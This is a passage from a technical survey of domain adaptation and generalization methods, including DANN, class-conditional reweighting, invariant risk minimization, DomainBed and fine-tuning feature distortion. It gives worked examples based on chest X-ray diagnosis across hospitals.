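These are large gains for a method that uses no target labels. In the opposite direction, from MNIST to real house numbers, DANN did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of about 25%. The gains on text were small. On twelve pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, DANN beat the same small network without alignment on nine, tied on one and lost on two, and its largest gain was 2.2 percentage points.

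Adaptation also worked without alignment on the review data. An earlier method, which learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs, improved accuracy on the target category while making the categories easier to tell apart. This is consistent with the theorem, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to contradict the theory. The theorem only gives an upper bound on target error, and a model's error can be well below that bound when the divergence is large.

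### A perfect alignment that fails

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that a model can have no source error and perfectly aligned features but still be wrong on every target example. In their demonstration, the input is a single number x, spread evenly over an interval in each domain.

| Domain | Inputs | Label is 1 when | Feature z | Label is 1 when |
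|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (−1, 0) | x > −½ | x + 1 | z > ½ |
| Target | (1, 2) | x < 3/2 | x − 1 | z < ½ |

On the raw inputs, a classifier that outputs 1 when x is between −½ and 3/2 is perfect in both domains. After the inputs are mapped to features, the features z in both domains are spread evenly over (0, 1), so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But each z now has opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier's output for a given z is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error gets every target example wrong.

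Ben-David and colleagues' bound still holds. Alignment reduced the divergence to 0 but raised the best joint error from 0 to 1, and a developer without target labels cannot detect that increase.

Aligning the domains with a target feature of 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. The features would again fill (0, 1) evenly in both domains, and the rule "answer 1 when z > ½" would be right everywhere. But nobody can tell the two alignments apart using only source labels and unlabelled target data. The loss comes entirely from the method, since the original inputs allow a perfect classifier for both domains.

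### When the label proportions differ

In that example, half of the labels are 1 in each domain. If the proportions differ, every perfect alignment causes errors, including the best one. Zhao and colleagues proved that

R(f, S) + R(f, T) ≥ ½ (D_label − D_feature)²,

provided that D_label is at least as large as D_feature. D_label is the distance between the label distributions of the two domains, and D_feature is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

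The proof compares true labels with predicted ones. By the triangle inequality, D_label is at most the sum of three distances: from true to predicted labels in the source, from the source's predictions to the target's, and from predicted to true labels in the target. The model computes its predictions from the features, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the distance between the two sets of predictions is at most D_feature. Within each domain, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error rate. Therefore

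√R(f, S) + √R(f, T) ≥ D_label − D_feature.

For any two error rates a and b, √a + √b is at most √(2(a + b)), and squaring gives the result. Zhao and colleagues also showed that using a separate feature extractor for each domain does not avoid the bound.

Suppose 50% of films are positive at one hospital and 90% at the other, and alignment is perfect. Then D_label is 0.383 and D_feature is 0, so the two error rates must sum to at least 7%.

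A simpler argument gives a much higher figure. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier must call the same share q of films positive at each. Its error rate at a hospital is at least the difference between q and the true share of positives there. The two error rates therefore sum to at least |0.5 − q| + |0.9 − q|, which is never below 40%. For example, a classifier that makes no errors at the hospital where 50% of films are positive has q = 0.5, so it is wrong on at least 40% of films at the other. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound for classifiers that must give a positive answer equally often to two groups of people.

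With the real proportions of positives (34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH), perfect alignment would make the network almost useless. Its error rates at the two hospitals would sum to at least 33%, while answering "no pneumonia" for every film would give a sum of 35.4%.

Aligning the features only partially lowers the minimum error. If the feature distributions still differ by a total variation of t, meaning that the probability of any set of feature values differs by at most t between the hospitals, the shares of positive predictions can also differ by up to t. The minimum in the 50%/90% example then falls from 40% to 40% − t. A developer can therefore lower the minimum by reducing c in DANN, but this makes the domains look less alike and increases the divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

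Neither result implies that the trade-off curve slopes down, because both apply only to models with aligned features. A model without aligned features can still diagnose patients correctly at both hospitals if the diagnosis can be determined from the films alone.

### Target accuracy rises and then falls

To test this in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs drawn from three collections of digits: MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The digits occur in different proportions in each collection. In all four tasks, target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept increasing. The decline was more pronounced when they made the proportions less alike, for example by removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and keeping all of USPS as the target.

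The pattern fits the theory, but target accuracy can also fall late in training for other reasons. Ganin and colleagues saw it fall slightly on photographs of office objects. The fall became much larger when they switched off the domain classifier, so alignment cannot have been the main cause there. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) give better evidence for the label explanation in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. On digits with skewed class proportions in the source data, DANN's accuracy fell after a few passes through the data, but it kept rising when they corrected the alignment for the difference in proportions between domains.

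The decline is hard to avoid in practice. Stopping at the peak would preserve most of the gain, but finding the peak requires labelled target data, which the method is supposed to work without.

### Information that alignment removes

The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues treats the features as fixed. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) examines what happens when training chooses them. It shows that restricting a classifier to a given set of features can lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, but can never lower the best joint error and may raise it. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) summarises this as "invariance hurts adaptability". Aligning features across domains helps only if it lowers the divergence by more than it raises the joint error, which the paper notes nobody can guarantee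 in practice.

An example from Johansson and colleagues shows how alignment can keep the wrong information. In a hospital version of it, each film has a shadow score and a marker score, both between −1 and 1. A film is positive when its shadow score is above zero. The two scores always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. Each score on its own is evenly spread in both domains.

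A network that keeps only the shadow score can classify every film correctly in both domains. One that keeps only the marker score can classify every source film correctly by reversing the score's sign, but it then gets every target film wrong. Both networks have zero source error and zero divergence, so they score equally on DANN's objective. No other method could choose between them from the same data without a further assumption.

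A network can lose information by giving different inputs the same features. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the inputs −0.7 and 1.3 both become 0.3, although their labels are 0 and 1. Johansson and colleagues derived a new bound on target error that includes a term for this loss. The term is zero if the input can be recovered from the features. Otherwise it depends on target labels, so a developer cannot measure it. Johansson and colleagues suggest training the network to reconstruct its inputs from its features, which should limit how much information is lost.

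Their bound also requires only that the source contain the kinds of input that occur in the target, rather than that the two distributions be equal. The proportions can differ because a developer can reweight the source examples. To test this, they used MNIST as the source and removed one digit class after another from a second copy of MNIST, which served as the target. A network trained on the source alone has already been trained on every digit in the target, but DANN did steadily worse as more classes were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few classes were missing but eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

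In the same experiment, Johansson and colleagues froze DANN's features and fitted a new classifier to them with target labels. It was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. This suggests that lost information was not the main problem. The features still separated the target's classes, but the classifier trained on the source misclassified target examples. The same is true of the one-dimensional example, where a classifier refitted to target labels would make no errors in the target domain.

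### Aligning class by class

The usual response is to match features within each class, positive films to positive films and negative films to negative films, instead of matching all of NIH's features to all of Mount Sinai's. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition *generalized label shift*. It allows the share of positives to differ between domains, so a perfect classifier can satisfy it. They proved that when it holds, the source and target error rates add up to at most twice the source error rate in the classifier's worst class.

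Class-by-class alignment has to replace overall alignment. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on fairness criteria, proves that when class proportions differ between domains, features that satisfy both kinds of alignment carry no information about the label. In the 50%/90% example, if positive films have the same feature distribution at both hospitals, and so do negative films, then each hospital's overall distribution mixes the same two distributions in different proportions. The overall distributions can be equal only if positive and negative films have identical feature distributions.

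The target films have no labels, so a method cannot match the classes directly. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, describes one approach that gives each class its own domain classifier. Such a method has to rely on the model's guesses about each target film's class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the source. In the example, each positive source film would get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each negative one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and DANN would then align the target with the reweighted source.

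The weights depend on the target's proportions, which the method has to estimate. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of positive films and 80% of negative films at the source hospital, and calls 74% of target films positive. If its error rates are the same at the target hospital, the weights w₁ for positives and w₀ for negatives must satisfy

0.4 w₁ + 0.1 w₀ = 0.74,
0.1 w₁ + 0.4 w₀ = 0.26.

The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, which are the correct values. The algorithm repeats this estimate after each pass through the data.

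In their tests, Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 digit tasks with different classes missing from the source or the target. The reweighted version of DANN beat the original on all 100, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gain was larger when the label proportions differed more. On standard benchmarks, where the classes are fairly balanced, it gained between 1 and 3 points. They then discarded 70% of the source examples in half of the classes:

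| Benchmark with skewed source | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted, estimated proportions | Reweighted, true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On Office-Home, skewed proportions had removed nearly all of DANN's benefit, and reweighting restored much of it. The figures somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in real use, because each is the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. Reporting the best accuracy also favours plain DANN, whose accuracy can fall later in training, so reweighting's advantage may be larger than the table shows.

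*Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) also estimates the target's label proportions and matches features within each class, and it reports better results than competing methods on several problems. Bouvier and colleagues weight features instead of labels. When they strongly changed the source's label proportions, methods based on aligned features got much worse on digits and office objects, while their method remained robust.

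Reweighting does not fix every failure. In the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, both domains have 50% positives, so the correct weights are all 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DANN, which can still learn the alignment that reverses the labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore add a condition to their guarantee. Matching the reweighted features is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same in both domains, which can be checked only with target labels.

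### What this implies for an unseen domain

All of these theorems concern one source and one target. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues also holds if Indiana replaces NIH as the target, but then the divergence and the best joint error are both computed for Mount Sinai and Indiana. Aligning Mount Sinai with NIH controls neither of them. In the one-dimensional example, suppose an unseen domain has inputs between 3 and 4. If the feature extractor subtracts 1, as it does for the target, the features fall between 2 and 3, where the classifier has no training data.

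The lower bounds also do not imply that error must be high in the unseen domain. Suppose features are perfectly aligned across three hospitals where 50%, 70% and 90% of films are positive, and the classifier calls 70% of films positive at each. Its error rate is at least 20% at the first and last hospitals, but it could be zero at the second. If a method makes features look the same in every domain, including unseen ones, at least one domain must have an error rate of at least half the largest difference in label proportions. This limit weakens or disappears if the unseen domain's features differ from the rest.

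These results show that alignment can reduce accuracy on the target domain, and that success there does not guarantee success on other domains. They do not establish a trade-off between target accuracy and accuracy on unseen domains.

Class-by-class alignment would give a guarantee for Indiana if positive films there had the same features as positive films at Mount Sinai, and likewise for negative films. The classifier's error rate in each class would then be the same at both hospitals, so its overall error at Indiana could not exceed its error in the worse class at Mount Sinai, whatever share of Indiana's patients had pneumonia. But the training procedure uses unlabelled target films to align the classes, and it has none from Indiana. Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave the harder problem of domains without any data to future work.

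## Invariant features and domain-specific features

Aligning features across the training hospitals does not guarantee that a model will work at a new hospital. Other researchers look for features that are associated with the same diagnosis at every training hospital, hoping that the association will also hold at new ones.

### What has to stay the same

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) splits a model into a representation Φ, which computes features from an input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The two form an *invariant predictor* if w is the best possible classifier on those features in every domain. For the usual losses, this means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every domain where those features occur.

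Neither alignment nor this property implies the other. Suppose lung shadows are more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If that is only because Mount Sinai's patients are older, a film with a shadow may be equally likely to show pneumonia at both hospitals. If it is because pneumonia is more common at Mount Sinai, a shadow means a higher chance of pneumonia there than at NIH, as in the earlier example of label shift.

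| Requirement | What must match across domains | Older patients | More pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | P(features) | Shadow fails | Shadow fails |
| Class-by-class alignment | P(features given label) | Shadow fails | Shadow passes |
| Invariant predictor | P(label given features) | Shadow passes | Shadow fails |

Class-by-class alignment does not keep the overall error constant either. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) bounds the risk in a new domain by the source risk plus two terms, one for differences in the features of each class and one for differences in the label proportions. The second term remains when the first is zero. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of negative films and 40% of positive ones has an error rate of 8.5% where 10% of the films are positive, and 22.5% where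 half are.

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much accuracy invariance can cost. One input, X₁, causes the label Y, and Y causes another input, X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²,
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The variance σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best rule that uses X₁ alone is invariant, because it is Y = X₁ in both domains. The best rule that uses both inputs changes from 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first domain to 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second, but its mean squared errors are 0.91 and 0.95, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant rule. If X₂ no longer depends on Y in a new domain and is always 100, the two-input rule fitted to the first domain has an error of about 8,300, while the invariant rule has an error of 10. Alignment would remove X₁, the only useful input in that new domain, because its spread differs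 between the training domains.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, or *IRM*, searches for the most accurate invariant predictor. It chooses Φ and w to

minimise the sum of R(w∘Φ, e) over the training domains e,
subject to w being the best classifier on the features Φ in every e.

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every domain each time the features change. The practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty and minimises the sum over training domains of

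R(Φ, e) + λ × (slope of R(w·Φ, e) at w = 1)².

Here Φ outputs the prediction, w is a single number that multiplies it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking the predictions would lower the risk in a domain where they are overconfident, as would stretching them where they are underconfident. The slope is zero when neither change would lower the risk.

The coloured digits described earlier come from this paper. Their colour predicts the label better than their shape does in training, but it misleads in the test domain. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so a model that treats it as 85% reliable is overconfident in the first (slope +0.087) and underconfident in the second (slope −0.087). A model that treats shape as 75% reliable has a slope of zero in both. Colour gives the lower risk in training, so in a choice between these two models,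 the objective would favour shape only if λ exceeded about 19.

| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network trained on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy was 16.6 percentage points lower than ERM's in the training domains and 49.8 points higher in the test domain. Nothing in its training labelled colour as the problem. IRM used only the difference between the two training domains, where colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time.

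### How many training domains it takes

Two training domains were enough for the digits, where only one feature was misleading, but real images may contain many such features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every domain and d_e other features have a relation that varies by domain. They assumed unlimited data from each of E training domains. If the input is a linear function of the features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when E is greater than d_e, but with d_e or fewer training domains its best solution uses domain-specific features.

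The reason is that features that vary across domains can be combined into one that appears stable. Suppose each film has two marker scores with independent noise of variance 1. For positive films, the scores average 0.5 and 1.5 at one training hospital, and 1.5 and 0.5 at the other. Negative films have the same averages with the signs reversed, at these and any other hospital. Neither marker is invariant, but the sum of the two averages 2 for positive films at both hospitals. A classifier that uses the sum is right 92% of the time at each, and the same rule for using the sum is best at both, so the classifier satisfies IRM's constraint. At a third hospital, where the scores for positive films average 0.5 and −1.5, it is right only 24% of the time.

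Training on the third hospital as well would rule out this classifier, because no weighted sum of the two markers has the same average at all three hospitals unless both weights are zero. In general, each training domain adds one condition that the weights must meet, and each domain-specific feature adds one weight that can be adjusted to meet these conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more domain-specific features than training domains. The original guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues, also for the linear case, required even more domains.

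For non-linear models the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training domains and all features everywhere else. With many domain-specific features, nearly all training inputs are handled using only invariant features, so the model's penalty is almost zero and IRM's objective hardly separates it from a truly invariant model. In a sufficiently different domain, the constructed model treats almost every input as an ordinarily trained model would, and it is wrong nearly every time if the domain-specific features reverse strongly enough. The theorem proves only that IRM's objective permits such a model, and training may not find it. Still, the objective provides no reason to expect better results in distant domains, which IRM was designed for. Similar results hold for several later variants, including one that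 penalises differences in risk between training domains.

Other researchers found that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail in simpler settings. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances and do worse than ordinary training in new domains. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM's performance can drop sharply when the misleading feature is strongly correlated with the label.

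A feature can also be invariant but useless. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, give the example of image-processing traces that every domain shares. They propose testing each part of a representation directly, first by replacing it with values from other images to see whether correct predictions become wrong, and then by keeping only that part and replacing the rest to see whether correct predictions stay correct.

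### The case for keeping domain-specific features

Even a method that identified the invariant features perfectly would discard information. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with a classifier that tells dogs from fish in photographs and sketches. Their argument has four steps:

1. In some domains, a domain-specific feature reveals something about the label that the shared features do not. In a photograph, the sea in the background suggests a fish, but a sketch has no background.
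2. A model limited to shared features cannot use this information.
3. In photographs, it therefore knows less about the label than a model that uses both kinds of feature.
4. If the background means the same thing in an unseen domain, the limited model is at a disadvantage there too.

Bui and colleagues proved the third step as a statement about mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In the domain where the specific feature helps,

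I(all features; Y) = I(invariant features; Y) + ε,

where ε is the extra information from the first step. They define invariant features as ones with the same distribution in every domain, but the argument applies equally to invariant predictors, since any restriction on the features can only lose information.

Losing information does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose a shadow gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time and a marker does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the shadow is still more likely to be right, so adding the marker does not change any diagnosis. It does improve the probabilities, because the chance that the shadow is right rises to 90% when the marker agrees and falls to 63% when it does not. If the marker is right 95% of the time, as at NIH in the earlier example, discarding it lowers accuracy by 15 points. If the invariant features determine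 the label completely, ε is zero and discarding the other features loses no information about the label.

The fourth step is the weak one because, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge, nothing guarantees that domain-specific information from the source domains is relevant in a new one. Chattopadhyay, Balaji and Hoffman (2020), in *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance*, argue that with more source domains, some of the test data is more likely to resemble at least one of them. This is plausible for drawing styles, where a quick doodle resembles a sketch more than a photograph. It is less convincing for hospital markers, because two hospitals with similar films may use the marker in opposite ways.

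### Models that keep both kinds of feature

Chattopadhyay and colleagues let each source domain use its own part of a shared network. For each domain, the network learns a *mask*, a set of probabilities that determine how often each neuron in the final layers is switched on. During training, an image passes only through the neurons in those layers that its domain's mask has switched on. A penalty discourages different domains from using the same neurons. For two masks, the penalty is roughly the number of neurons they share divided by the number that either uses, so it is 1/3 if each mask uses two neurons and they share one. The classification loss still encourages domains to share neurons that help in all of them.

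For a new image, the method averages the predictions it makes with each domain's mask. The team also tried giving more weight to the masks of the domains the image most resembled. This made little difference in unseen domains and significantly reduced accuracy in the source domains, though they suspect the result depends on the dataset. This finding counts against their explanation that the benefit comes from relying on the most similar source domain. They report competitive accuracy on the standard benchmarks PACS and DomainNet.

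Bui and colleagues use two feature extractors. The first is trained adversarially, as in DANN, so that the domain can't be predicted from its features, while the second learns features that do predict the domain. A penalty pushes the covariance between the two sets of features towards zero, which removes linear dependence between them but not every other kind. The final classifier uses both sets. To favour domain-specific features that also help on new domains, the training procedure repeatedly treats some source domains as unseen and adjusts the second extractor to do well on them. The method was competitive on standard benchmarks and did better than invariant features alone on digit images with coloured backgrounds.

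Both methods fix how the model uses domain-specific features before it is applied to the new domain. If a feature's relationship to the label reverses there in a way it never did in training, neither method can detect the change.

### Relearning a feature without labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents a method that can detect a reversal. It uses a model based on stable features to assign provisional labels to films from the new hospital, then uses those labels to learn how the domain-specific features relate to the true label there. The provisional labels contain errors, but the method can correct for them.

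Let Ŷ be the provisional label. If a₁ is its accuracy on positive films, a₀ its accuracy on negative ones, and M the domain-specific feature, then

P(Y = 1 | M) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | M) + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1).

In the earlier two-feature example, the marker is reliable at NIH and misleading at Indiana, while the shadow is right 80% of the time at both. If the shadow supplies the provisional labels, a₀ = a₁ = 0.8.

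| | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marker-positive films provisionally labelled positive | 77% | 38% |
| Corrected chance that a marker-positive film shows pneumonia | 95% | 30% |
| Accuracy with the shadow alone | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy with the shadow and the relearned marker | 95% | 80% |

The correction recovers the marker's true reliability at each hospital without any labels. The method then combines the two signs by adding their log-odds and subtracting the overall log-odds of pneumonia. When the signs disagree, the model follows the marker at NIH and the shadow at Indiana, which no single fixed rule could do. But the method needs unlabelled films from Indiana, so Indiana is no longer strictly an unseen domain.

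The paper proves that with enough unlabelled data, the method reaches the best possible classifier on these features under three conditions:

- The stable feature has the same relation to the label in the new domain as in training.
- The stable feature is informative there. Accuracy just above chance is enough, although a weaker feature requires more data.
- Within each class, the stable and domain-specific features are independent.

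The stable model must also give accurate probabilities, since the method uses them to estimate a₀ and a₁.

Label shift breaks the first condition, because the same shadow then indicates a different chance of pneumonia at each hospital. A model trained where pneumonia is common would produce badly wrong provisional labels where it is rare. The third condition fails if both signs tend to be wrong on the same films. In the extreme case, the marker appears exactly when the shadow does, so every marker-positive film receives a positive provisional label. The formula then gives 1.33, which the algorithm cuts to 1, so it treats the marker as always right even though it is right only 80% of the time.

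The experiments include one artificial dataset that satisfies the independence condition and one that violates it. They also include PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in which each style in turn serves as the test domain.

| Test | Ordinary training | Stable features only | With relearned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 27.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| Artificial data, independent features | 9.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
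| Artificial data, dependent features | 11.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| PACS: photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS: art | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS: cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| PACS: sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

On the digits, the method came close to the 89.9% accuracy of a network trained on labelled test-domain data. It also worked on the data that violated the independence condition. The paper suggests that the violation may have been mild in the test domain, or that a weaker condition is enough. Provisional labels do not help if they come from a model that relies on the misleading feature. When an ordinary network learned from its own predictions on the independent artificial data, its accuracy stayed at 9.9%.

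The gains from relearning on PACS were only 2 to 3 points, and on Camelyon17, a medical imaging dataset, all methods performed about equally well once properly tuned. The large gains therefore come from data that researchers built to contain a strong feature whose correlation with the label reverses between domains.

### Does invariance training help in unseen domains?

By 2020, several years of papers had reported that specialised methods beat ordinary training in unseen domains, but they had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under equal conditions, using its test suite, DomainBed, which covered seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the process three times, which required training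 45,900 networks.

They also compared three ways of choosing the settings: by accuracy on fresh data from the training domains, on a training domain left out for the purpose, and on the test domain itself. A developer facing an unseen domain cannot use the last method. The figures are average accuracies over the seven datasets.

| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | DANN | Best method |
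|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| A left-out training domain | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| The test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. On the coloured digits, averaged over the choice of test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the settings were chosen on the test domain, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they were chosen on the training domains. IRM's loss of advantage is to be expected, because a network that uses colour scores higher on the training domains, so choosing settings by accuracy there counteracts the penalty.

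Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and note that other methods might benefit from the same improvements.

The choice of datasets may explain much of the result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that, except in the coloured digits, the domain changes how images look but probably not which label is correct. For example, a photograph and a cartoon of a dog have the same label. These datasets are therefore close to covariate shift, where a sufficiently flexible model faces no conflict between domains and an invariance penalty has little to remove. The benchmark shows that invariance training rarely helps on such data, but only one of its datasets, the artificial coloured digits, tests the case where a feature's relationship to the label reverses.

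In 2026, Yeom and colleagues and Cheng and Li both reported that their new methods improved results on multi-domain benchmarks. These gains come from their own experiments, the kind of evidence that DomainBed called into question.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose all settings using the training domains. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements and that none is consistently best. One method had the highest average accuracy on kitchen videos with sound, 64.9% against 59.8% for ordinary training, but came last at diagnosing faults in motors.

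The detailed results are somewhat more favourable to the specialised methods than that summary. With several training domains, three of the eight methods beat the average accuracy of ordinary training in all ten combinations of task and input type. One of the three, JAT, which trains features adversarially to hide the domain, gained between 0.5 and 4.1 points. MOOSA, which adds self-supervised tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, made the largest gain of any method, scoring 78.2% on motor faults against 69.9% for ordinary training. A network trained on data from the test domain scored 99.9%, so MOOSA closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and that network. Three of the researchers who made the comparison had also developed MOOSA.

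## How fine-tuning distorts what a pretrained model has learned

Invariance methods need labelled data from several domains, but a developer who adapts a pretrained model often has labels only from the target domain and relies on pretraining for everything else. The pretrained network already turns an image into useful features. One option, called *linear probing*, is to keep those features fixed and train only a new output layer. Full fine-tuning trains the features along with the output layer and usually gives higher accuracy on the target domain.

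*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) found that full fine-tuning can also give much lower accuracy on other domains. It attributes this to *feature distortion*. Training changes the features only along directions in which the target data vary, while the output layer adjusts to the changed features. Inputs that vary in other directions keep their old features, which no longer match the output layer.

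### A worked example

This example adds numbers to a two-dimensional illustration by Kumar and colleagues. The correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂ for every input. The pretrained network computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ and b₂ both start at 1/√2, or about 0.71. The output layer multiplies this feature by a weight v, which starts at 0. The feature needs no change, because setting v to √2 makes the network correct for every input. However, x₂ is 0 in all the target data, so the data don't show how the answer depends on x₂.

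If the developer trains only the output layer, v rises to √2, where the network fits the target data. The learned rule, x₁ + x₂, is right for every input because the pretrained feature already combines x₁ and x₂ in the correct proportions.

In full fine-tuning, b₁ and b₂ can change too. With very small training steps, the weights follow

rate of change of v = g b₁,
rate of change of b₁ = g v,
rate of change of b₂ = 0,

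where g is a shared factor that reaches zero when v b₁ = 1 and the network fits the target data. The weight b₂ never moves because x₂ is 0 in every training example. The first two equations imply that v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, so v² − (b₁² + b₂²), the squared output weight minus the squared length of the feature, keeps its starting value of −1. Combining this with v b₁ = 1 gives v = 0.88 and b₁ = 1.13, and the learned rule is

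v b₁ x₁ + v b₂ x₂ = x₁ + 0.62x₂.

This rule also makes no errors on the target data. But if an unseen domain contains the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the network predicts 0.62 instead of the correct answer, 1.

Here, x₁ + x₂ is the best rule in every domain, so doing well in one domain doesn't require doing worse in another. The loss comes entirely from the training method.

### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues proved a general result for networks in which both the features and the output layer are linear. They make these assumptions:

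- The correct answer depends on the input through a small number of features, in the same way in both domains.
- The pretrained features are close to the correct ones.
- The target data vary in only some directions. For example, inputs might have 10,000 dimensions, the target data might span 5,000 of them, and the network might compute 100 features.
- The shifted data also vary in directions that the target data lack.
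- The output layer starts at zero or at random values, and training proceeds in very small steps.

Under these conditions, a fully fine-tuned model's error on the shifted data stays above a fixed level throughout training. That level is positive if the pretrained features are good enough. It is higher when the output layer starts further from its ideal value, and when the features depend more on directions missing from the target data.

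The example shows why no stopping point works. To get the coefficient of x₂ right, v would have to reach √2. But v and b₁ grow together, so b₁ would reach 1.58, giving the rule 2.24x₁ + x₂, which is badly wrong on the target data. The general proof has the same structure. Either the output layer stays far from its ideal value, which causes errors in the directions that training did not change, or it gets close, but the features change so much in the process that errors appear in the target directions.

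Kumar and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layer. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the error on shifted data from training only the output layer becomes negligible relative to the error from full fine-tuning. On the target domain, full fine-tuning has the lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because only full fine-tuning can correct them.

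The requirement for good features matters because an error in the features can cancel the distortion. If pretraining had produced the feature 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which gives x₂ too much weight, training only the output layer would give the rule x₁ + 1.33x₂. Full fine-tuning would give x₁ + 0.73x₂, which is slightly closer to the truth.

### Ten shifted datasets

To test the theory on real networks, Kumar and colleagues adapted pretrained image models to six target datasets and measured the models' accuracy on ten shifted datasets. The shifts included from sketches to photographs, from North American satellite images to African and European ones, and from ImageNet photographs to artistic renditions. They chose all training settings using target data. The third method in the table, *LP-FT*, trains the output layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network.

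| Training method | Target data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything (LP-FT) | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the output layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The average gap was 7 points, raised by three datasets with gaps of about 18 points or more, and the median was 4.5. The largest gap, 24 points, was on DomainNet, a dataset of sketches and other image styles. Full fine-tuning also did worse there on the target sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so that result is not a trade-off between domains. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the small training set, about 20,000 images, may be responsible.

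Some of the shifted domains were not strictly unseen. The satellite model, for instance, had been pretrained on unlabelled satellite images. The theory relies on such coverage because it assumes that pretraining has already produced features that work in both domains.

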